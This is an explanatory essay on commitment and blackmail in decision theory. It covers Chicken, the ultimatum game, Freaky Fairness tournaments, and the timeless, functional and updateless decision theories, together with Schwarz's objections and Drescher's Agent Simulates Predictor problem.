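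### Not receiving the message

Once the first driver has removed his steering wheel, both drivers want the second driver to know. The second driver loses 1 by swerving if he sees the commitment, but loses 50.5 on average if he misses it and follows the coin. He would still prefer that the first driver had known beforehand that he never looks, because the first driver would then have kept his wheel.

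Schelling points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat is useless if the threatener can't communicate it to its target. A child crying too loudly can't hear a threat meant to quiet him, and nobody can intimidate a witness into giving false testimony if the witness is in custody and can't be told what to say.

In the blackmail game, being unreachable protects the victim only if the blackmailer knows about it before he commits to his threat. If she pays whenever a threat reaches her, he needs at least a one-in-three chance of reaching her, so he does better not to threaten her when he knows his chance is lower. But if he wrongly believes that she reads everything, he commits to the threat, she never sees it, and she loses 5.

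Making yourself unable to receive threats may also mean missing useful offers. The tactic isn't obvious to people, either. In a laboratory bargaining game where players could commit to not seeing the other side's demand, they learned to do so only after a considerable time.

### Freaky Fairness

When Wei Dai worried about programs that prove an unfair commitment, he assumed that the receiver could not avoid learning of it. He had been thinking about *Freaky Fairness*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it that describes a tournament in which players submit programs at the same time. Each program receives the source code of all the others before it chooses a move. Payoffs are in money, which the programs can transfer to one another.

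The post proposes a program that works as follows.

1. It calculates the security value of every player and every group of players, meaning the most they can guarantee themselves if everyone else works against them.

2. It checks whether every other program is an exact copy of itself.

3. If they all are, it plays its part in the outcome with the largest total payoff. The programs then share the money according to the Shapley value, which is the average amount a player adds when the players join a group one at a time, taken over every possible order.

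4. If any program is different, it does whatever holds the combined payoff of the differing programs down to their security value.

Suppose the drivers in Chicken could pay each other and both submitted this program. Each can guarantee himself only −1, by swerving, but together they can get 4. The Shapley value gives each of them 2, so one goes straight, the other swerves, and the driver who went straight hands over 3. If one driver submits "always go straight" instead, the other driver's program detects that the two programs differ and goes straight too. They crash, and the driver who was trying to get 5 gets −100. The most he could get by submitting anything other than a copy is −1.

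The original post overstated its result for games with more than two players. *Freaky unfairness*, a reply by benelliott, describes a game in which three players each nominate someone, and anyone with at least two nominations gets $300. If all three use the program, each gets $100. If two of them abandon it together, they can both nominate one of themselves and split the $300 for $150 each, whatever the third does. No player gains by switching alone, so the program still yields a Nash equilibrium, but it can't stop players from ganging up. Two-player games don't have this problem, because the players already share the largest total available.

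A more practical weakness is that the program accepts only exact copies. It would reject a program that behaved identically but used spaces instead of tabs, as cousin_it noted.

### One-sided and consensual proof

The tournament protects the fair drivers because each has to submit a program before seeing the other's. Wei Dai had pointed out that outside a tournament, one driver might prove that he runs "always go straight" before the other has chosen a program. It would then be too late for the other to deter him with a program that punishes him.

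Wei Dai therefore distinguished two ways of proving which program a player is running. In a one-sided proof, a trusted device takes the sender's code, checks it and passes the result to the receiver, who can't avoid learning it. In a consensual proof, both sides enter code, and the device reports success only if the two entries match and are the sender's real code. A bully can still claim to be running "always go straight", but the receiver can decline to enter that program, and without proof she has little reason to yield. Wei Dai concluded that Freaky Fairness needs consensual proof to be possible and one-sided proof to be impossible.

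He also suggested how two AI systems might carry out a consensual proof. Each could rebuild itself from scratch while the other watched, or they could agree on a new program, build it together and transfer all their resources to it. Both methods need the receiver's participation, whereas a machine whose code anyone could read would have no such protection.

The author cousin_it objected that even consensual proof isn't enough, because each side must also know that the other has received the result, and know that the other knows this, and so on. He imagined a player who submits an honest copy of the fair program but secretly tampers with the tournament so that his program receives garbled versions of everyone else's code. The opponent's program receives the fair program's code and cooperates, but the cheater's program misidentifies the opponent as an enemy and plays to win, so the cheater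 profits from his own program's mistake.

Wei Dai replied that the programs could ask each other what they believed, since a program with known code can't lie. But the cheater could arrange to miss that answer as well. This resembles the two generals problem, in which two armies must attack together but the enemy may capture their messengers. Each general wants confirmation that his last message arrived, but the enemy could capture the confirmation too, so it also needs to be confirmed.

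Wei Dai then proposed a way to make cheating unlikely rather than impossible. The programs exchange random ones and zeros over a channel that their owners can cut but not read, and each treats the other as a friend only if it has received a certain number of ones by a deadline. To cheat, an owner must cut the channel after one program has reached that number and before the other has. He can't see the count, so he has to guess when to cut, and his chance of guessing correctly approaches zero as the required number grows. This addresses the worry about interruptions only for agents that can set up such a channel and keep their owners from reading it.

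### When the earlier committer loses

In some games, an agent does worse if others see its commitment. If a player in rock-paper-scissors visibly commits to rock, the opponent plays paper and wins. An army that sends all its troops to the northern pass in view of the enemy leaves the southern one open to attack. A general can still gain a great advantage by occupying a hill before the enemy does, but he loses if the enemy learns his plans before he gets there.

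Bargainers sometimes prefer to go second because an opening demand reveals information. If neither side knows what a painting would sell for, a seller who asks $400 may discover too late that the buyer would have paid $900.

Committing to a random choice can remove the danger of being exploited. A player who visibly commits to choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can't be exploited, so long as the opponent can't see which one comes up. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows more generally that a leader who can commit to any mixture does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, if the other player gives a best reply. Going second may still be better than leading, as it would be against someone who had committed to rock.

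A mixture can even be worth more than a definite commitment. In the example with the two firms, the leader could commit to making a lot 51 percent of the time and a moderate amount otherwise. The follower, knowing the percentages but not the result of the draw, would still do slightly better by making little. The leader's expected payoff would then be 2.49 instead of 2. But such a commitment is harder to verify, because an observer can infer little about the percentages from one choice.

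In the ultimatum game, a responder can hurt herself by committing early to too low a minimum. Suppose the proposer expects her to reject an unequal split and is ready to offer five dollars. She then binds herself to accept four dollars or more and to refuse anything less. When he learns of this, he offers exactly four. Her commitment protects her from lower offers, but he also learns the least she will accept. She could instead bind herself only to refuse less than four, leaving open how she would respond to four. But if the proposer believes that she would accept any offer she hasn't bound herself to refuse, he will still offer four.

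### The general condition

A commitment can help when the other side's best reply to it leaves the committer better off than not committing. Let *r* be the probability that the other side sees the commitment in time, *s* what the committer gets if the other side does, *m* what it gets if the other side doesn't, and *v* what it gets without committing. Committing is better than not committing if *rs* + (1 − *r*)*m* > *v*. If *s* > *v* > *m*, this requires *r* to exceed (*v* − *m*)/(*s* − *m*).

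| Commitment | Seen in time (*s*) | Missed (*m*) | Without committing (*v*) | Chance of being seen must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight in Chicken | 5 | −47.5 | 2 | 94% |
| Make a lot in Bagwell's example | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Punish a victim who doesn't pay | 2 | −1 | 0 | 33% |
| Play rock | −1 | 0 | 0 | Never pays |
| Accept $4 from a proposer who would offer $5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Never pays |

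The thresholds assume that the other side responds in its own interest to a commitment it sees, and otherwise acts as it would have without the commitment. A proposer who misses the four-dollar commitment still offers five dollars, so the responder does better if the proposer doesn't notice it.

In practice, the responder may not know the most the proposer would offer. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that his limit is four dollars and a 70 percent chance that it is five. If she has to commit without knowing which, she should demand four dollars, which she is sure to get, because demanding five would get her only $3.50 on average. If she could learn his limit before committing, she would get $4.70 on average, so committing early costs her an average of 70 cents.

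Waiting is also risky, because the proposer may commit to offering one cent while the responder is making inquiries. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, study this trade-off in games where each player can move in either of two periods. The responder should wait if the chance that the proposer commits first is below about 15 percent. Above that, she should take the certain four dollars, even though the proposer would probably have given her five. *The Commitment Races problem* describes this pressure to commit too soon.

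## How does timeless reasoning answer a threat?

The drivers, bargainers and firms described so far had to do something in advance to be believed, such as throwing out a steering wheel or signing a contract. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai designed their theories to make this step unnecessary. If a victim who follows one of these theories would have gained by binding herself to refuse a blackmailer, she refuses when the time comes, even though she never bound herself.

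### A node for the decision procedure

A causal graph has a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each fact to the ones it directly influences. In Newcomb's Problem, a person's character influences both what she chooses and what the predictor expects, and the prediction determines what is in the closed box. To evaluate an act, a causal agent imagines setting that act's node directly, then works out what changes further along the arrows and keeps everything else fixed. No arrows lead from her act to the contents of the box, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better to her, however likely she thinks the box is to be full.

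*Timeless Decision Theory* keeps this method but adds a node for the output of the agent's decision computation. Arrows lead from that node to her act and to any prediction of it. She evaluates an option by setting this node instead of the act, so she imagines the prediction changing along with the act. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, she then expects an average of $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

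*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one correctly showing a different number while the other still shows 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function both "subjunctively depend" on it. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the agent's function, so the prediction depends on that function just as the act does, without anything travelling back in time.

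Functional decision theory, a restatement of the timeless approach for academic readers, differs from causal decision theory in two places. Here *V* is the payoff, *x* is what the agent has observed, *F*(*x*) is the output of her decision function when she observes *x*, and do(…) means setting a node's value by intervention.

- A causal agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected *V*, given do(act = *a*) and given that she has observed *x*.
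- A functional agent picks the *a* with the highest expected *V*, given do(*F*(*x*) = *a*).

Causal and functional agents differ in which node they set and in how they use an observation *x*. A causal agent discards every possibility that *x* rules out. A functional agent uses *x* only to identify which output she is choosing, and she still counts the cases in which she would have observed something else.

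The second difference matters if the predictor's boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent sees the million dollars, which the predictor put there because it expected her to leave the other $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes. A functional agent asks what follows if her function outputs "take both" on seeing a full box, and concludes that she would then probably have seen an empty one. With the same 99 percent predictor, she averages about $990,000 if she leaves the $1,000 and $11,000 if she takes it, so she leaves it. Many people find this absurd, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker who pays in town is in the same position.

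*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in a philosophy journal, with new cases meant to count against its rivals. One rival is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. An evidential agent can lose money to a letter that contains no threat. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth and never lies writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay.

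An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would be a sure sign that her house is sound. But her decision affects only when the letter comes, not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 10 percent and the predictor makes no mistakes, a homeowner who pays gets the letter 90 percent of the time and loses an extra $900 on average. One who refuses gets it only when she has termites, and loses nothing extra. Causal and functional agents both refuse, but only the functional agent takes into account that her refusal changes when the letter arrives.

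The method needs a graph that shows what depends on the agent's function, and nobody has a general way to construct one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that if a function in fact outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "pay" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows in ordinary logic. He asks why the agent doesn't suppose instead that she is the kind of person who pays, which is at least possible. The difficulty matters little in simple blackmail cases, because the victim only needs to know how the blackmailer's prediction varies with her policy.

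### Deciding before remembering

When Wei Dai asked in 2009 what should replace causal decision theory, Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, proposed a procedure for an agent who knows some fact X. The agent first sets that knowledge aside, keeping only enough to understand the problem. She then chooses a rule of the form "if X, then do A; otherwise do B". Finally, she recalls whether X is true and follows the rule.

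A blackmail victim who reasons timelessly chooses between the rules "if a threat arrives, pay" and "if a threat arrives, refuse" without taking into account that she has already received a threat. She treats it as still undecided whether she will be threatened, and that may depend on which rule she picks.

Wei Dai objected that anyone could claim to reason timelessly. Even someone who would give in to a threat would benefit from making the claim, so nobody should believe it without proof. Nesov replied that this was a separate problem. An agent who knows that others won't believe her gains nothing from a costly rule, so she doesn't choose it. She still sometimes finds a better plan than an agent who considers only the present moment.

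Wei Dai turned the same idea into updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program with preferences about how the world, described as a larger program, should run. When it receives an input, it finds every place where the world runs it on that input, along with anything else that logically depends on its answer. It then gives the output that leads to the best overall result on average, and that average still includes the possibilities its input has ruled out.

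The worked example is "counterfactual mugging". A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it expects that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and paying now brings the agent nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays. Even with an imperfect predictor, paying is the better policy if the predictions are right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

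In this first version, the program picks an output only for the input it has received. A revision in February 2010 made it pick a policy, which assigns an output to every possible input. This matters when copies of an agent have to act differently. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees 2, and they win only by pressing different buttons. A policy that assigns a different button to each number solves the problem directly. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to rank policies, although their paper uses the simpler formula for single acts.

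The economist Robin Hanson tested these claims on a case of deterrence. Player A can cheat player B, and B can then punish A, which also harms B. B would like to commit to punishing A, but once A has cheated, B would rather not.

Suppose B loses 4 when A cheats it and 1 more if it punishes A. A cheats only if it predicts that B won't punish, and its predictions are right 90 percent of the time. If B's policy is to punish, A cheats it 10 percent of the time and B loses 0.5 on average. If B's policy is not to punish, A cheats it 90 percent of the time and B loses 3.6 on average. Yet once A has cheated, punishing raises B's loss from 4 to 5. Wei Dai blamed B's updating. Because B treats the cheating as a fixed fact, it compares 4 with 5 and doesn't compare the two policies' average losses.

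Timeless and updateless decision theory can differ here, as Yudkowsky conceded. A timeless agent updates on what it sees. It can still pay the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker once it reaches town, because it can reason that if it didn't pay, it wouldn't have got the ride. But suppose a timeless B intended to punish cheating and believed that A would never cheat a punisher. If A cheats anyway, B learns that this belief was false and may no longer have a reason to punish. An updateless B still punishes, because it ranks its policies as if it hadn't yet learned that A cheated. Yudkowsky was unsure whether even an updateless B would punish if it had been certain that A would never cheat a punisher, since B would then be facing something it considered logically impossible.

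Wei Dai didn't think the problem was solved either. A might decide to cheat no matter what it predicts about B, expecting B to foresee this and conclude that punishing is pointless.

### The blackmail game with a predictor

In the blackmail game, the victim loses 2 by paying and 5 if she refuses and the blackmailer carries out his threat. Now suppose he can predict how she would respond.

1. The victim has a policy, which is either to pay if threatened or to refuse.

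2. The blackmailer predicts her policy, and his prediction is right with probability *p*.

3. He threatens her only if he expects her to pay.

4. If he has threatened her and she refuses, he always carries out the threat.

A victim whose policy is to pay receives a threat whenever the blackmailer reads her correctly, so she loses 2*p* on average. If her policy is to refuse, she receives one only when he misreads her, so she loses 5(1 − *p*) on average. Refusing is better if 5(1 − *p*) is less than 2*p*, which is true when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

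| Accuracy of the prediction | Average payoff from paying | Average payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −2.5 |
| 71.4% (5/7) | −1.43 | −1.43 |
| 90% | −1.8 | −0.5 |
| 99% | −1.98 | −0.05 |

An updateless victim makes this comparison whether or not she has been threatened. A functional agent reaches the same result by choosing what her decision function outputs for the input "I have been threatened", taking into account that the blackmailer's prediction depends on that output.

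A causal victim instead takes the threat as given, so she weighs −2 against −5 and pays. The accuracy of the prediction doesn't affect her choice, because the prediction is already in the past when she chooses. She therefore loses 1.8 on average to a blackmailer who is right 90 percent of the time, whereas she would lose 0.5 on average with a policy of refusing. Before he made his prediction, she would have paid up to 1.3 for a device that bound her to refuse.

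A victim who would give in might also have paid to make herself unreachable, like the victim who never opens her letters. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of functional decision theory that an agent who follows it never expects to be worse off for learning something. In this game, a victim who refuses has no reason to avoid her letters, since reading a threat doesn't change what she does.

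The threshold for refusing depends on the size of the demand. If the victim would lose *d* by paying and *h* if the threat is carried out, refusing is better when the blackmailer's accuracy *p* exceeds *h*/(*h* + *d*). Lowering the demand from 2 to 0.5 raises this threshold to 91 percent. Timeless reasoning therefore sometimes recommends paying, and a blackmailer who knows roughly how well he predicts could lower his demand until paying is the better policy.

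The victim's policy protects her by changing how often she is threatened. In the original game, she should refuse if a policy of paying would bring her more than two and a half times as many threats as a policy of refusing. If the threatener's behaviour doesn't depend on her policy, refusing only leaves her worse off.

A victim who refuses to pay is better off than one who pays, even if blackmail remains profitable, because the blackmailer predicts each victim's response separately. At 90 percent accuracy, he gains an average of 1.8 from each potential victim who would pay and loses an average of 0.1 on each who would refuse, so blackmail is profitable as long as more than one potential victim in nineteen would pay.

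### The baron and the countess

The victim does well in this game because the blackmailer responds to her policy. Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a model in which she responds to the blackmailer's policy instead. Armstrong was recounting Yudkowsky's analysis of blackmail from a workshop held shortly before, and he took responsibility for any errors.

A baron and a countess have had an affair. If it comes out, each loses 100. The baron wants the countess to give him 10 to keep quiet. She can pay or refuse, and he can choose among rules that make his behaviour depend on hers. For each rule, he works out what she would do if she knew he was following it.

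| Baron's rule | Countess's best reply | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the affair whatever she does | Not pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The last rule is blackmail, and it gives him the most, so he adopts it and she pays.

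The baron and the countess both reason correctly in this model, and each correctly predicts the other. The countess loses because she treats the baron's rule as something she can't influence, and he knows this, while he considers how she would react to every rule he might follow. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two agents can't both hold this position over each other, because each would have to be right that the other takes his or her rule as fixed.

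If the countess held this position instead, the result would be reversed, even with the same payoffs. She would ask how the baron would react if she paid and how he would react if she never paid. A baron who took it as given that she never pays would get −100 from blackmailing her and 0 from keeping quiet, so he would keep quiet and she would lose nothing. If he relied on a fallible prediction, as in the game above, refusing would be her better policy when he was right more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) of the time.

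Armstrong adds that the predictor in Newcomb's Problem is in the same position as the baron. It follows the rule "fill the box only for people who leave the other one", and the person choosing has to take that rule as given. So taking an opponent's rule as fixed isn't always a mistake, since it earns the one-boxer a million dollars even though the countess loses 10 by doing it. Somebody in a superior position to the baron could also protect her. Her brother the archduke might announce that he will shoot the baron for blackmailing her or revealing the affair, and a baron who takes this as fixed would do neither.

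In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky disputed that the countess is bound to lose. He argued that the model shows only that a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed, and that she could decide not to pay whatever the baron does. He thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". The reply was that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably did this, so every agent that anyone knew how to build had the same design flaw as the countess. *The Blackmail Equation* therefore doesn't establish whether timeless agents pay. It shows that the outcome depends heavily on which side treats the other's policy as settled, and the model assumes an answer to that.

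### Paying one dollar to avoid ruin

In the blackmail game, a victim who refuses and is threatened anyway loses 5 when she could have lost 2. Schwarz thinks this is a plain mistake, and he chooses numbers that make it look worse. In his example, a woman has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, though not infallible. The woman is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't build a reputation.

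Schwarz says a blackmail victim should obviously pay. A functional decision theorist would tell her that if she were the kind of person who refuses, she probably wouldn't have received the threat. Schwarz questions how that is relevant, since she has received it and can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

The theory is less reckless than the example suggests. If ruin is as bad for the victim as losing a million dollars, refusing a one-dollar demand is the better policy only when the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. At an accuracy of 99.99 percent, a policy of refusing would cost her $100 on average and a policy of paying about $1, so an agent following the theory would pay. But Schwarz can stipulate any accuracy short of perfection, and above the threshold the theory does recommend that a person facing ruin refuse to pay the dollar.

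Defenders reply that the victim is choosing a policy, which should be judged over all the cases it governs. If a thousand victims in the original game all refuse, a blackmailer who is right 99 percent of the time threatens about 10 of them, and they lose 50 in total. If they all pay, he threatens about 990, and they lose 1,980. Schwarz is looking only at the 10 who are threatened despite refusing. Each of them would have lost less by paying, and he doesn't dispute the rest of the arithmetic.

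One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that if the blackmailer never errs, a person who refuses never gets threatened, so Schwarz's case can't happen. If the blackmailer errs occasionally, the commenter said, refusing rarely goes badly and functional decision theory still does better overall. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He accepted that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and on that test the causal agent generally does better.

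Another defender suggested that the person reading the threat can't assume she is real. She might be the version of herself that the blackmailer imagines as he makes his prediction, in which case her refusal would keep the real person from being threatened. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument has some force if the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them in such detail that the simulation can think, but very little if he just reads their faces.

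Schwarz also questions whether functional decision theory evaluates policies over the right set of cases. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born. So the theory recommends that he have children and be miserable, although his choice can't affect whether he exists. A man in the same position who follows causal decision theory has no children and a better life. The problem arises from counting everyone who ever ran the same procedure, including people whose choices are long past. A blackmail victim avoids this problem if she considers only how her own disposition affects her own chance of being threatened.

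### Refusing out of pride

Schwarz prefers another way to get an agent who won't pay, which is to keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. If a victim is so proud that she would rather see both herself and the blackmailer harmed than pay, refusing is her best act even after the threat has arrived.

In the blackmail game, her satisfaction at refusing would have to be worth more than 3. If it were worth 4, refusing would leave her at −1 and paying at −2. A blackmailer who knows this has no reason to threaten her. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent who cares about what happens to others. He notes that evolution may have done something similar with people.

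Pride and timeless reasoning can still lead to different choices. The proud victim refuses however accurate the blackmailer's predictions are, while the updateless victim refuses only if their accuracy is above the threshold. The satisfaction a proud victim gets from refusing is also fixed, so a bad enough threat outweighs it. If that satisfaction is worth 4, she gives in when the threatened harm is 7 instead of 5, because refusing would leave her at −3. An updateless victim facing a harm of 7 still refuses if the blackmailer's predictions are right more than 78 percent of the time.

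### What the word "rational" applies to

Schwarz judges whether an act is rational by the situation the agent is actually in, and he treats how she got there as a given. He grants that an engineer might do well to build agents who refuse blackmail, but he denies that this makes refusing rational. Many decision theorists have long accepted that an irrational disposition can benefit the agent who has it.

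Yudkowsky and Soares apply the word "rational" to the procedure that produces an act. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They would find it strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that a loving parent would hide from her daughter. They also object to causal decision theory because an agent who follows it would choose to rewrite itself. Some defenders of causal decision theory accept this and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and then do another.

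The two sides also judge decision theories by different standards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them only on dilemmas they regard as fair, in which payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how it reasons. This excludes cases where someone punishes agents just for following functional decision theory. Schwarz suspects that they defined fairness to fit their theory, since a causal theorist would say that a payoff which depends on what a predictor has already put in a box doesn't depend on the agent's choice. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment about the one-dollar case from premises the other accepts.

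A recent essay, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, proposes a way around the deadlock. In its example, a near-perfect predictor demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. Making the threat has a small downside for him, and he wouldn't have made it if he hadn't expected payment. Everyone agrees that a person who could bind herself to refuse before he made his prediction should do so. The essay generalises this to a "great commitment", in which she resolves now to do in every later situation whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do. She then acts like a functional decision theorist, but she refuses the threat because she has committed herself, and she only has to defend making the commitment as rational, not the refusal itself.

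The essay tests this on a harsh example adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected her to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She sees a bomb in the left-hand box. Under functional decision theory, she should take that box and burn to death, because the policy of taking it would almost certainly have spared her both the bomb and the cleaning. In the essay's version, she weeps, reaches for the glitter, finds that she can't betray her past self, and takes the bomb.

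This makes it easier to understand how a person might behave this way, and it means Schwarz and his opponents can agree on more than they seemed to. Both can say that it is wise to bind oneself in advance and that the act, taken by itself, makes things worse. The essay's author nevertheless prefers another view and thinks the timeless theorists are much closer to the truth.

The new framing doesn't give a causal agent every reason that a timeless one has. A causal agent benefits from a commitment only through what it can still cause. If a blackmailer made his prediction last week from a good model of her as she was then, a resolution she makes today is too late to influence him, so she has no causal reason to apply it to his threat. A timeless agent refuses him anyway. The essay describes this as a minor gap for human beings, since hardly anyone has predicted them in enough detail for it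 to matter.

A larger difficulty is that the victim can't tell from the great commitment which policy to follow. The essay calls the commitment good by definition, because it means doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. To identify that policy, she needs to know how accurately the blackmailer predicts her and whether he responds to her at all, and the essay leaves such details for later research.

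## What does moving first mean when agents predict each other?

A victim deciding whether to refuse a blackmailer has to know whether he is responding to her policy or she is responding to his. If they can watch each other act, the later mover responds to the earlier one. But agents that predict each other can respond to choices that nobody has made yet. A blackmailer may write his letter on Monday because of what he expects his victim to do on Friday.

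An agent moves logically first if the other agent takes the first agent's choice as given when reasoning, regardless of who acts earlier in time. The baron moved logically first against the countess because she treated his rule as fixed.

### Who is reasoning about whom?

In August 2009, Wei Dai suggested that logical order depends on who can simulate whom. Suppose a large program has a small program's source code and enough computing power to run it, but the small program can't run the large one. The small program can then treat the large program's choice as depending on its own. The large program simulates the small one's choice and has to pick the best response to it.

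In Chicken, a small program that knows it faces such an opponent goes straight and gets 5, while the large program swerves and gets −1. Even if the large program swerved an hour before the small one started computing its move, it would still be yielding.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case of blackmail in which the victim can move logically first even after the blackmailer has copied its source code. A rogue researcher obtains the original source code of a rich AI system that trades shares. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the system will pay. After he takes the code but before he decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. He knows this and has to predict whether it will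 do so.

A causal agent does not rewrite its code, because nothing it does now can affect what the researcher finds in the old code. If he finds that the system will pay, he will release the virus whether or not it has since rewritten itself, and a system that can no longer pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

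A timeless agent reasons that the researcher, working through its original code, will predict the same choice it makes now. It therefore rewrites itself, and the researcher, foreseeing this, never releases the virus. The rewrite happens after the theft, but the researcher's decision depends on it.

Logical order is harder to assign when both sides predict each other. If each program can run the other, each choice is an input to the other, and neither clearly comes first. Wei Dai wanted a logical order because game theorists solve games like blackmail by starting from the last move and working backward. They need an order of moves to do this, and they can no longer use the order in time.

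### Stupid winners

Wei Dai came to the question through a game for three programs. The host builds two of them. One has the goal of making paperclips and the other of making staples, but both follow timeless decision theory and neither can change its own code. A contestant supplies the third program, whose code the other two can read. The host then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling either which opponent it has. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

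| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Program defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the contestant submits a causal program, which always defects. A timeless program that gets to play is equally likely to face the other timeless program, which will make the same choice, or the causal program. If it cooperates, it gets 5 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2.5. If it defects, it gets 1 either way. So it cooperates, and the causal program gets 6. A timeless program in the contestant's place would have got 5, so even a contestant who believes in timeless decision theory should submit a causal program.

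Yudkowsky replied that he had designed his theory for problems in which payoffs depend on what an agent decides, whereas here they depend on how its decision responds to the decisions of others. He also asked what would happen if the timeless programs had a policy of defecting whenever the contestant submitted a causal program. A contestant who foresaw this would submit a timeless program to get 5 instead of 1. But if the contestant submits a causal program regardless, the policy lowers each timeless program's average from 2.5 to 1. The result again depends on which side treats the other's policy as fixed, and Yudkowsky called this an open problem for his theory.

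Yudkowsky nevertheless objected to the idea that a stronger agent must move second. In Chicken, this would mean that computing power harms the agent that has it. He held that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power or knowledge, since it can always use less computing power or act as it would have without the knowledge. He took such regrets as a sign that the agent's decision theory is inconsistent. He added that since both drivers want to move logically first, probably neither will, and the right solution won't involve a fixed order. Someone in the discussion suggested that the agents might randomize, as they do in games with simultaneous moves, but nobody developed the idea.

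Wei Dai doubted that a strong agent could just use less of its power. Its opponents may reason the same way and hold back too, and an opponent that can't simulate it can't check that it has held back. An agent that everyone knows is weak has neither problem, so it seems to move logically first without having to do anything. Wei Dai asked why timeless decision theory should lead to such "stupid winners", and said he would feel much better if someone could show that this outcome was reasonable. He wondered whether he was like someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes and can't see why people who seem foolish keep winning a million dollars.

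Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that his theory has this result. An agent too weak to work through "I simulate you simulating me" can't use the theory, and in simple cases the calculation ends after a few steps. He also denied that an agent that predicts a choice must give the best response to it. The large program in Chicken can decide what it will respond to, and if it yields whenever it predicts that its opponent will go straight, it encourages others to go straight. However, a small program that can't model its opponent can't learn that the opponent will refuse to yield, so both may crash.

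More computing power is useful in games where an agent wants to be unpredictable, such as rock-paper-scissors. One participant imagined a tournament of this game in which programs could read each other's code, had equal computing time and had no source of random numbers. Another suggested that each program could stay unpredictable by starting with some number, scrambling it repeatedly until its time had almost run out, and using the result to choose rock, paper or scissors. If there is no shortcut through the scrambling, an opponent with the same computing time can't learn the result soon enough to use it, but one with twice the time could, and would win.

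### Drescher's problem

In April 2010, Gary Drescher, a writer on decision theory, simplified these cases into a version of Newcomb's Problem called Agent Simulates Predictor.

1. The predictor can't simulate the agent. It knows only that the agent is updateless and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, and it bases its prediction on that.

2. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether it has put $1 million in the closed box.

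3. The agent now regards the prediction as certain. Whatever it imagines itself choosing, the closed box has the same contents, so taking both boxes seems to be worth an extra $1,000.

4. The predictor can work out steps 2 and 3 without simulating anything. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty.

The agent gets $1,000. If it couldn't simulate the predictor, it would still treat the prediction as depending on its choice and take only the closed box. A predictor that understood this would have filled that box. The ability to simulate costs the agent $999,000, even though its simulation is perfectly accurate.

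This is consistent with Wei Dai's original updateless theory. Under that theory, an agent chooses its policy without taking its observations into account, but it doesn't have to set aside the results of its calculations. The agent here has observed nothing and learned about the prediction by calculating.

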